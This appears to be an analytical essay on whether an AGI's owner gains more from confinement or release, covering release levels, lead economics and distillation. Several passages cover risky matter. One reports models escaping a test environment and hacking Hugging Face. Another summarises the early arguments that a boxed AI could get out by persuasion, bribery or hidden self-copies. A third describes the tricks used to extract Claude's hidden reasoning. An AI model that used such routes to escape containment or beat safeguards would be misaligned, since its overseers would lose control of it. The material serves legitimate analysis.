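# Would the owner of a boxed AGI keep it confined or release it?

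## What a boxed AGI is and what it means to release it

A boxed AGI is an artificial general intelligence whose owner limits its contact with the outside world. The owner may disconnect it from every network, allow only a few chosen people to talk to it, or let only written answers leave the building. Releasing the system means lifting some of these limits. The many ways to do this differ in what the owner gives up and whether the owner can reverse the decision.

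AGI here means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores systems from 0% to 100% using test batteries designed for people. When the AI company OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally AGI was already here, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) quotes one researcher who dates AGI to the first large language models and another who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less reading. Even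 while people disagree about what counts as AGI, an owner faces the choice between confinement and release as soon as a system is good enough to put the owner ahead of rivals, who would gain by having it too.

A rival would most want the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model, given enough computers to run it. A working system usually includes other parts, such as the databases it draws on and its standing instructions, but producing the weights accounts for most of the cost. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $40 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and a few cents for answering one query with it. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost. The owner is whoever holds the weights and decides how to use the system, which could be a company, a state, or in principle a single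 person.

### The steps from confinement to release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's own servers, open to other people's programs through an interface (an API), downloadable, and fully open. Researchers still start from this scheme, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* did in October 2026. But the scheme classifies systems by what outsiders can access, so everything that happens inside the developer's organization counts as "fully closed". The owner of an AGI needs finer levels at the closed end, and another level at the open end for a system that acts by itself.

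A fully confined system has no outside contact. It sits behind an air gap, meaning it has no network connection to other computers, and perhaps only a small group knows it exists. Taken literally, full confinement makes the system useless, since even the owner gets nothing out of it. This describes a system that is in storage or that its owner has paused.

A little further along, the system can act in the world only by answering questions, and people decide what to do about the answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed this kind of system, which they called an "oracle", in *Thinking inside the box* (2012).

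The next stage is internal deployment, in which the owner's staff use the system. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. They also expect Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only stated product is a safe superintelligence, to keep every earlier system in-house. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and said that an internal model had generated it. That model was more capable than Astra, the best model OpenAI was offering to customers. According to the AGI Society, Astra formalised and verified the proof.

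With restricted access, a small set of approved outsiders can use the system on the owner's terms, as selected companies could with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026. A public paid service gives the same kind of access to anyone who pays. In both cases the weights stay on computers that the owner controls. This is usually called structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* credits to the researcher Toby Shevlane. The developer provides abilities through an interface where it can enforce rules, monitor use and cut people off.

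Publishing the weights ends that control. Anyone can download the model, although running the largest models takes more hardware than most people own. Solaiman notes that users can also more easily weaken or disable its safety controls. Weights can also become public without the owner intending it, or sooner than the owner planned. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

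The last form of release is free action on the internet, where the system itself sends messages, spends money, and writes and runs programs with few restrictions. This is what people usually mean by "unboxing" an AGI.

An owner can release an AGI in stages. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and studied possible harms between releases.

### Release to users and release to act

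The steps differ both in who can give the system tasks and in what the system can access, so they don't form a single scale.

| Step | Who can give it tasks | What it can reach | Can the owner reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside contact | Nobody, or a few custodians | Nothing | Yes |
| Questions and answers only | A few chosen people | Nothing directly; people act on its answers | Yes, though past answers stay out |
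| Internal deployment | The owner's staff | Often the owner's code, data and computers | Yes |
| Restricted access | Approved outsiders | Whatever the owner's interface allows | Yes, by revoking access |
| Public paid service | Anyone who pays | Whatever the owner's interface allows | Yes, at the price of losing customers |
| Published weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Whatever each holder connects it to | No |
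| Free action on the internet | The owner, and perhaps nobody else | The open internet | Only while the owner can still stop every copy |

"Release to users" means letting people outside the owner's organisation use the system. "Release to act" means letting the system act on the outside world with few restrictions. An owner can do either without the other.

The first version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to outsiders, in 2020, had users but could not act in the world itself. According to Solaiman, its interface allowed only queries. Customers sent text and got text back, and that text affected the world only when a person, or a program a person had written, used it.

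An AI system can act without having users. For example, Elon Musk plans to have Grok, his company xAI's model, read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, and match them to the people likely to find them interesting. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists this among internal uses of AI. Grok is also a public chatbot, but the matching would work just as well if it were not. The people reading the posts would give the system no instructions, yet it would determine much of what they see.

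The two kinds of release expose the owner to different losses. Giving outside users access shows rivals what the system can do, and a rival who buys access can train a new model on the system's outputs to copy some of its abilities, a practice called distillation. Letting the system act on the world may reveal little about its abilities to competitors, but the owner has to answer for its mistakes and may lose control of it. So an argument against selling access to an AGI does not necessarily apply to letting it trade shares or run a factory for the owner.

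### Keeping people out and keeping the system in

Confinement involves both physical security and containment. Physical security keeps people away from the system through guards, buildings, locks, hardware protection and staff vetting. Containment keeps the system from reaching anything its owner has not allowed. Older writing often did not distinguish the two. For example, the *Oracle AI* page on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the boxing debate took place, gives "boxing" as another name for physical security.

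Security against theft and confinement of the model protect against different things. A guard at the door can stop a thief but not a model that finds a flaw in the software around it. An air gap stops the model from sending a copy of itself away, but an engineer can still walk out with a hard drive. Some measures help with both, since an air gap also shuts out remote hackers, and this overlap may be why the two were easy to confuse.

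The difference matters most for internal deployment, because a system that no customer can use may look boxed when it isn't. Kwon and Casper describe how companies set up models for their own staff. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may be able to read the company's private code, write to experimental code and start training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do. Employees with the right permissions can change its instructions or connect it to other AI systems. Much of its value to the company comes from these permissions.

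Stix and colleagues argue that a company has less incentive to refine safeguards on a model it uses internally than on a public product, where the company's reputation and sales depend on them. Safeguards also often make a model less capable, which gives staff some reason to do without them. Stix and colleagues were largely inferring this when they wrote in April 2025, and they said that no public evidence showed which permissions internal systems had.

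In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including an unreleased one, in what it called a "highly isolated environment". The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI software, as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Admits Its AI Model Hacked Hugging Face During a Security Test* reports. No outsider had access to the unreleased model, but it still acted on another company's computers. OpenAI had set out to isolate this test, and everyday internal work, with the permissions that Kwon and Casper describe, probably runs under looser limits. Knowing that an owner keeps its best system in-house therefore tells us little about whether the system is boxed.

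### How the early debate framed the problem

The word "box" comes from a discussion that began on mailing lists and forums, long before anyone had a system to confine. The Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, defines boxing as isolating a powerful AI so that it cannot interact with the world, apart from limited communication with a human liaison. According to its entry, the two challenges are preventing the AI from interacting with the world and preventing it from convincing you to let it out. People played this contest between an AI and its guard as a game, with one person typing as the AI and another as the gatekeeper.

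An exchange from December 1998 shows how easily the question of whether an AI could escape crowded out the question of whether its owner would release it. Billy Brown had given six reasons why nobody could contain a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. Some were about software. He argued that no one had ever made a perfectly secure program, and that the AI would be a better programmer than the people who built its box. In his other reasons, the AI got out through people. It could persuade or bribe a keeper to release it, give away valuable programs with code for recreating itself hidden inside, argue in court that it was a slave, or win over reporters.

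Brian Atkins (1998), in a reply on the same mailing list, asked him to imagine a large corporation that develops an AI to bring down its rivals. The corporation keeps it in a guarded room, cut off from the internet and all other computers, with strict rules for anyone who deals with it. Such an owner has good reason to confine the AI, since its competitors could benefit from getting hold of it. But Atkins asked only whether the confinement would work, not whether the corporation might do better by selling access or sending the AI out to work.

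Later academic work gave the box a different purpose. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) treats it as a place where a careful team can test a system of unknown motives before using it. The owner intends to use the system more widely after the tests, and the open problem is how to run them safely. The paper hardly discusses why the owner would want that wider use or whether the owner should want it.

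One early reply argued that keeping an AI in a box is easy if the aim is never to let it out. The hard part is that a useful box must allow for release, so somebody has to decide when. Everyone the AI has helped from inside the box, with a stock tip or the formula for a drug, will want more help and will press for its release, even if the AI doesn't trick them.

The word "easy" looks optimistic after the break-in at Hugging Face. The other half of the reply also needs qualifying, because the stock tip and the drug formula got out while the AI stayed in. An owner can let answers out of the box for years without releasing the system that produced them. James Rogers, quoted by Dan Fabulich (2000) in another mailing-list discussion, thought that a constrained AI would be extremely useful even when it worked below its potential, and he would have put hard limits on its resources until better safeguards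 existed. If he was right, the AI can be useful without ever being released. Whether its owner would still want to release it depends on how much more the system could do outside and what the owner would lose by letting it out.

The question is whether confinement or release better serves the owner's interests. I assume that the system handles most intellectual tasks well and that its owner can get useful work out of it. I also assume that the owner is free to choose, so nobody has stolen the weights, no government has taken over the decision, and the system stays where the owner puts it. The owner can keep the system confined, use what it produces, and spend money on guards, secure buildings and stronger isolation. Or the owner can give users access to it, let it act in the world, or both, and collect whatever income and influence follow. Which option is better may depend on whether the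 owner cares more about how much it has or about its lead over rivals, since a release could easily make it richer while shrinking that lead.

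## The argument that an owner gains by keeping the system confined

An owner who cares most about staying ahead has a fairly simple case for keeping an AGI in its box. Nobody else has anything as good, anyone who gets access to it will start catching up, and the owner can have most of the benefit behind a locked door. Spelled out, the case has six premises:

1. The system gives its owner a lead over rivals, and that lead is worth a great deal.
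2. Releasing the system erodes the lead.
3. A confined system keeps most of its usefulness to the owner.
4. The owner can make the confinement hold, both against thieves and against the system itself.
5. The owner's rivals are far enough behind, and its finances strong enough, for it to hold back.
6. The decision belongs to the owner.

The conclusion is that the owner should keep the system confined and pay for the security this takes.

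People who make this argument usually have a "capable" owner in mind. Besides good engineers, such an owner needs a way to use what the system produces. It gains little from a better drug design if it can't test or sell drugs, or from a war plan if it has no army. It also has to pay for security for a year or more with no sales to cover the cost, and keep its staff from talking or leaving. The argument is only interesting if some real owner meets this description. A rich state does, and a large technology company with profits from other products comes close, but a start-up that must show its investors rising revenue does not. The argument also risks being circular, because one could dismiss every counterexample by calling any owner that fails to hold back "not capable".

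The argument requires all six premises to be true at once. If the owner is years ahead but the system can escape its box, confinement costs money and protects nothing. If the box is perfect but a rival will have an equally good system in three weeks, the owner has very little to protect. If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true would be about 26%. At 90% each, it would be about 53%. The premises aren't independent, since the wealth that pays for guards also lets an owner wait, so the joint chance is probably higher than these calculations give, though it can't be higher than the chance of the least likely premise.

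### Why a lead disappears when everyone has the same ability

Some uses of an AGI would benefit its owner only while others lacked one, though many, such as curing a disease, would be just as useful if everybody had one. A system that forecasts share prices makes money only while other traders lack it. Once they all have it, prices move before anyone can profit. Finding flaws in a rival's software is likewise useful only while the rival lacks the same system, because otherwise the rival can find and fix them first.

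A lead is a positional good, a term that the economist Fred Hirsch introduced in 1976 but never clearly defined. Later writers have used it in different ways. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) concludes from Hirsch's text that he meant scarce goods whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Hirsch's examples include Old Master paintings, leadership jobs and houses in quiet suburbs. Making more of some of these goods, such as status symbols, destroys what people wanted them for.

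First place in AI is a positional good. If an owner gives copies of its AGI to ten rivals, it no longer leads them. Hirsch contrasted positional goods with the "material economy", where technology lets output keep growing, and an AGI seems to belong to both. Its abilities remain useful when everyone has them, but sharing them ends the owner's lead. The premise that the lead is worth a great deal therefore assumes that the owner gains mainly from being ahead. A hospital charity that owned an AGI, for example, might see no loss in sharing it.

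Hirsch described competition for positional goods as zero-sum, meaning that one side can gain only what another loses. Tyssedal points out that this is strictly true only when supply is completely fixed. Two or three developers can be well ahead of everyone else, so an owner might share its system with a close ally and keep most of its advantage over the rest. Hirsch also thought that such competition tends to leave people worse off overall, because they spend more and more effort to reach the same positions. This could happen to owners who build ever more expensive bunkers to protect similar systems.

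*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) develops the same idea in detail for computer security. In its scenario, an AI lab decides when defenders and attackers get its newest model, and the two sides then race over software flaws. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is out. Giving both sides the new model at once speeds up both but leaves the attacker with the shorter process. Defenders do better when they get the model first, because they benefit from being more capable than attackers. The level of ability that both sides share doesn't help defenders and can even leave them worse off.

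Landolt and colleagues assume that whatever the attacker gains the defender loses, so their result fits contests like hacking better than it fits medicine. The result also concerns a gap between two groups outside the lab, and the lab doesn't compete with either. An owner who keeps an AGI for itself is in the position of the defender who got the model early, with every rival a generation behind.

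### How large the lead would have to be

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most ambitious claim about what a lead could be worth. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes the definition, which is technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination". An owner who could achieve that would have little reason to care about revenue from customers.

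In the book, Bostrom argues that whether one project could get so far ahead depends mainly on how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, with none far enough ahead.

His example for the middle case shows how a modest lead can become a large one. Suppose a project needs a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. After nine months the AI does most of the work of improving itself, so progress is much faster in the last three. If the project starts six months ahead of its nearest rival, it finishes at month 12, while the rival's AI doesn't take over most of its own improvement until month 15. Between those dates, the leader has a superintelligence and the rival's system still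 depends on its human researchers. The leader could use that time to disable the rival's project.

Six months is a plausible lead by historical standards. Bostrom compared six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted, and the gap between the first country and the second ranged from about one month for putting a person into space to about 60 months for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The gap for the atomic bomb was 49 months. But keeping a discovery secret doesn't stop others from making it too. British government cryptographers worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption, which now protects much of the internet, in the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academics found the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978.

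The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a private owner could turn a lead into domination. One question in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of this chapter, was whether a team with a billion-dollar budget could outcompete the rest of the world by becoming 10,000 times more productive. Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought other people would be more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets by force than to let it take over. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and unexpected jump in ability could give someone a decisive advantage.

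Another participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by using its few atomic bombs on Soviet cities. Someone else doubted it, since the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory and most of its industry. KatjaGrace found the suggestion plausible for the country but thought no small group inside the bomb project could have done the same. So a lead that would be decisive for a state might be worth much less to a company, because a company has no army and its government can overrule it.

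The argument for confinement can hold even if the owner gains less than domination. *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes an economic version of Bostrom's idea, in which feedback makes an early lead grow and followers find it increasingly hard to catch up. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. An owner might settle for even less, such as a year as the only firm that can design a certain kind of chip. But the smaller the gain, the more it matters what the owner gives up by not selling access.

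### What openness does to a lead

Bostrom also examined the opposite policy in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), in which AI developers promptly put their source code in the public domain and publish their ideas freely. This goes much further than selling access through an interface, but his analysis shows how exclusive algorithms contribute to a lead. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers can differ only in their computers and data, so more of them will be close to the front of the race.

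A tight race makes it hard to pause. Bostrom imagines that someone has built an advanced AI and needs six more months to design and test a way of controlling it. If rivals are close behind, a team that takes the six months may lose the lead to someone less careful. A tight race also makes it hard to use any safety measure that weakens the system. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer with a large lead could accept that slowdown, and only for a while.

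Confinement is a safety measure that weakens the system. An owner with a long lead over its competitors can accept the slower work and lost opportunities that result. If releasing the system would erode that lead, confinement also preserves the time that makes these drawbacks acceptable. An owner with a short lead, however, loses some of that lead by confining the system, which makes continued confinement harder to accept.

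Bostrom said he was judging what would be good for the world, and he left out the private benefits of openness, such as prestige and attracting researchers who want to publish. An owner would weigh some of the effects he discussed differently. Openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits of advanced AI. Most people would count that in its favour, but it gives an owner who hopes to be that small group a reason to stay closed.

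He also gave reasons why sharing an idea doesn't end its owner's advantage at once. Copying takes time and effort, so whoever had the idea first may have a short monopoly even if it is public. During that time they can profit from knowing before others what has become possible, for instance by trading on it. They may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. A mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore can profit from its own deposits even when other companies copy the method. Release therefore shortens the owner's lead by some months, and whether to accept this depends on how much those months are worth.

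### A worked example with invented numbers

The six premises don't quite establish the conclusion. A confined system that keeps "most" of its usefulness loses some of it, and the owner has to compare that loss with the value of the longer lead. A simple formula makes the comparison explicit. Keeping the system is better when

(b − s) × Tk − qk × C > r × Tr − qr × C

The left side is what the owner gets by keeping the system confined. Each month, the owner gains b from using the system itself and pays s for security, for the Tk months that its lead lasts. The chance of losing control of the system, qk, multiplied by the cost of that loss, C, is subtracted from the total. The right side is the same calculation for release, with monthly gains r, a lead of Tr months and a chance qr of losing control. The numbers below are invented, and the money could be in billions of dollars.

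| | Keeping | Releasing |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per month | b = 3 | r = 6 |
| Security cost per month | s = 0.5 | Not counted |
| Months the lead lasts | Tk = 12 | Tr = 6 |
| Chance of losing control | qk = 2% | qr = 5% |
| Cost of losing control | C = 200 | C = 200 |
| Total | 2.5 × 12 − 4 = 26 | 6 × 6 − 10 = 26 |

With these numbers, the owner does equally well by releasing the system or confining it. Release earns twice as much per month, but the lead lasts half as long. If the owner ignored the risk of losing control, release would be worth 36 and confinement 30. Confinement makes up the difference of 6 by cutting that risk from 5% to 2%, given that losing control would cost 200. If it would cost more than 200, the owner should keep the system confined, provided that confinement really is safer.

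Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the owner's choice. Suppose a rival builds an equally good system at month 8, whatever the owner does. The lead from confinement then lasts 8 months instead of 12, and the value of keeping the system falls to 16. Release is still worth 26, because its six-month lead ends before the rival catches up. For confinement to match that, the owner would have to gain 4.25 a month from the system instead of 3.

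Now suppose there is no early rival, but the owner finds better in-house uses for the system and gains 4 a month. The value of keeping it rises to 38, well above the value of releasing it. The owner might gain this much if the system became good at AI research, because the owner could then use it to build a better one.

The example treats release as one thing, but an owner could let the system act without taking on users, and might then keep the lead for the full 12 months. If the system earned 6 a month, the total would be 72 before accounting for any loss of control, and the owner would do better than by confining it as long as the chance of losing control stayed below 23%. Few people would call that an acceptable risk with an AGI. It is acceptable in this example because losing control is assigned a cost of 200, less than three times what the owner stands to earn. Someone who thinks an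 escaped AGI could ruin its owner, or everyone, would set that cost far higher.

The formula leaves out income after the lead ends, which favours confinement. It counts twelve months of gains from keeping the system but only six from releasing it, as if customers stopped paying on the day a rival caught up. If they kept paying just 1 a month for the other six months, release would be worth 32. But a company that sells access still has to guard the weights, and the table leaves out that cost. Security at 0.5 a month would reduce the value of release by 3.

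The formula also assumes that the choice is final and the numbers are fixed. An owner could keep the system confined for eight months, watch what its rivals do, and release it when one of them gets close. Published weights can't be recalled, so waiting has a value that the formula leaves out. Spending more on security should lower the chance of losing control, and the lead might grow instead of just lasting, as in Bostrom's example.

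The formula also leaves out effects on other people. C is what the owner loses if the system escapes, which could be far less than what everyone else loses, and no term covers the people who would have benefited from release. Landolt and colleagues include some of these effects in their own calculation, where the lab counts the defenders' welfare and subtracts what it loses by delaying a release.

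Withholding a system doesn't always protect the public. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) argues that withholding delays only people who have no other way to get a similar ability. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restricting the system gives the attackers an advantage. But Commey doesn't conclude that release is better, because release also helps opportunists and can cause irreversible damage. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to weights that anyone can download with few restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

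### What AI researchers expect owners to do

The values of b and r aren't public, but people who work on AI have opinions about how they will compare. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025, about what companies would do with AI systems that could significantly speed up AI research. Such a system need not be an AGI, but it raises the same choice, because it helps whoever has it build the next one.

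Twenty of the 25 gave a clear answer. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Some of those six thought it would vary by company, with Meta, for instance, more inclined to openness than OpenAI.

Field and colleagues give a higher figure in their abstract, where 17 of the 25 expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments. They don't explain how they got 17, and adding the ten who expected secrecy to the six with mixed answers gives only 16. The abstract's wording is looser, though, and could include someone who expects companies to sell a weaker version and keep the best one. Ten out of 20 is the better figure for how many expected the models themselves to be kept for internal use.

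The interviewers also counted how many transcripts contained each reason.

| Reasons to keep the model internal | Transcripts | Reasons to release it | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving a competitive advantage | 12 | Financial pressure | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security, or stopping abilities from spreading | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
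| | | Outside customers find more valuable uses | 4 |
| | | Knowledge will spread anyway | 3 |

These are counts of mentions, so they don't show how many people found a reason convincing. Financial pressure came up in ten transcripts, but only four people expected public release, so at least six saw the pressure without clearly expecting it to lead to release. One start-up founder thought it would, and said people overrate the chance of secrecy, because the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to show investors that revenue is growing. A researcher at one of the leading companies gave a different reason for release: these companies know far less about every other field than about AI, so they have a lot to gain from trading with people who know those fields.

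Most of the reasons bear on one of the six premises, but limited computing power gives the owner another reason to keep the system confined. A company can't use the same chips to serve customers and run its own experiments at the same time. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. If that is right, a company may keep its best model internal because its own research is the best use of the hardware, even if no rival would learn anything from a release.

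A later article, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), describes an "incentive flip", the point at which a system speeds up its owner's research so much that using it is worth more than selling it. In the worked example, this happens once b exceeds 3.

The sample can't support precise percentages. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. Ten of them came through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants, and the rest through papers and workshops on related subjects, so people who already took self-improving AI seriously were probably overrepresented. Only seven worked at a leading AI company at the time. One author worked out the categories of reasons alone, so his judgement couldn't be compared with anyone else's. Anthropic's model Claude helped sort participants by whether they expected secrecy, release or something in between.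 If two people had been put in a different group, half would have become 40% or 60%.

The participants were also predicting what companies would do, not what would be most profitable. A company might release a system against its own interests because its investors insist, or hold one back out of caution when selling it would have earned more. They generally used "internal" to mean that the public couldn't buy the system, so the ten who expected secrecy were not predicting that owners would keep such systems confined.

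## How release erodes an owner's lead

Rivals can train their own models on a released AGI's answers, use it for their own research, and learn from its existence that such a system is possible. If the owner publishes the weights, they can also download the system itself. A system that acts freely could also end its owner's lead without any rival's help. But a lead also shrinks while the system stays boxed, so the relevant measure is how much faster it shrinks after a release.

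### Training a rival model on the system's answers

In distillation, a rival sends a large set of prompts to the stronger model (the "teacher"), saves the answers, and trains its own model (the "student") to produce similar text. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do it with any model it can query, even without the weights.

The reasoning a model writes before its final answer is the most useful thing to copy, because it shows a student model how to reach the answer. Developers therefore hide or summarise it, and rivals try to recover it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Anthropic's model Claude write out its reasoning inside the answer. Two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, saved the coded reference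 that Claude returns in place of its hidden reasoning, opened a new session, and got Claude to turn the reference back into text. Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

These campaigns grew quickly in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described 16 million exchanges that three labs made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven labs and given counts for five of them.

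| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the labs reached it through resellers who opened thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller. If an owner sells access to the public but forbids its rivals to buy it, some of them will probably buy it anyway.

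Other developers have complained of the same thing. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a February 2026 letter in which OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to collect and train on that data.

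Anthropic saw no such attempts on Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, which the public can't use. That is fairly good evidence that restricted access protects a model from distillation, although Anthropic can only report the attempts it detects.

### What distillation does and doesn't transfer

A small model can pick up some of a larger model's abilities by training on its answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with smaller "student" models trained this way. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 97.3% and the largest student scored 94.3%. The smallest student, with about a twentieth as many parameters as the largest, still scored 83.9%. It fell much further behind on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%, the largest student 62.1% and the smallest 33.8%.

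Distillation also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer come close to the leaders with several times less computing power, but probably not with ten times less, which is roughly the handicap many Chinese labs have. A distilled model still needs a lot of its own training by trial and error, and it may do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar work.

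Kimi K3 is an example of how the transfer can fall short. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing institutes had K3 attack 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so on 20 of the 41, on average. The Decoder, a news site, suggested that distillation might explain the weakness. One possible reason is that a student model can't learn from answers its teacher refuses to give. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to models whose safeguards its staff thought weaker.

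Refusals don't stop all of an AGI's abilities from being copied. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distilling a leading model can help a student model develop dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. General reasoning carries over to other tasks, and the owner can't make the AGI refuse to reason without losing its customers.

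### Rivals as users, and rivals as onlookers

An owner who sells access to its AGI also lets rivals use it for their own AI research. Alibaba used Claude for research on model architecture and to build practice environments for training its own models. Zhipu used it to write training tasks, filter data and grade other models' answers. SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs.

With an AGI, the help rivals get with their own research could matter more than distillation. Copying the leader mainly helps a rival catch up, as Epoch AI points out, whereas new ideas could put the rival ahead. The owner would have the same assistant and probably more computers to run it on, but everyone who paid would now get a speed-up that only the owner had while the system was confined.

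An owner loses some of its lead even to people who never use the system. When one lab makes a breakthrough, others learn that it is possible and put their effort there, which Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months, some using several times less computing power.

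An announcement can erode an owner's lead even without a release. When OpenAI disclosed its Navier–Stokes solution, every competitor learned what an unreleased model could do. To avoid this, an owner would have to keep the system's best results secret, as well as the system itself. A release still reveals more than an announcement, because users can find out what the system is good at and how fast it runs. Outsiders have used the speed of OpenAI's smaller models to guess their size.

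### Publishing the weights or letting the system act

Once the weights are public, rivals don't need to distil the model. They get all its abilities, including those that distillation copies badly, and can continue training it from where the owner stopped. The owner keeps only its other advantages, such as more computers, better data and a head start on the next model.

An owner that releases the weights can't recall them either, and as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, it permanently loses the ability to monitor use and update safeguards. In October 2026, for example, researchers at Epoch AI got GLM-5.3, Zhipu's open-weight model, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. By then, Zhipu could no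 longer have kept that ability to itself. The need for expensive hardware gives the owner some protection at first, but models that fit on a consumer graphics card have tended to match the leading models' performance within a year.

An owner could also lose its lead by letting the AGI act freely. An AGI that trades, negotiates and runs programs on other people's computers might copy itself somewhere its owner can't reach, so that the owner no longer has the only copy. It might also start pursuing something other than what the owner asked for. The owner may then have no useful system at all, which would leave it worse off than if it had published the weights, since a publisher can still use its own model.

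How likely this is depends on the system's motives and on how well the owner can supervise it. Experience so far is a poor guide. OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026, and the company evidently stayed among the leading developers, since it released GPT-6 Astra two months later. But an AGI that meant to stay out might be much harder to get back.

### How far behind rivals are

Most measurements compare the leading companies' public models with open-weight models, which anyone can test, or with Chinese models, and many models are both open-weight and Chinese. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) are among the newest.

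| Measured by | Models compared with the leaders | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models, general ability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Best open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
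| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
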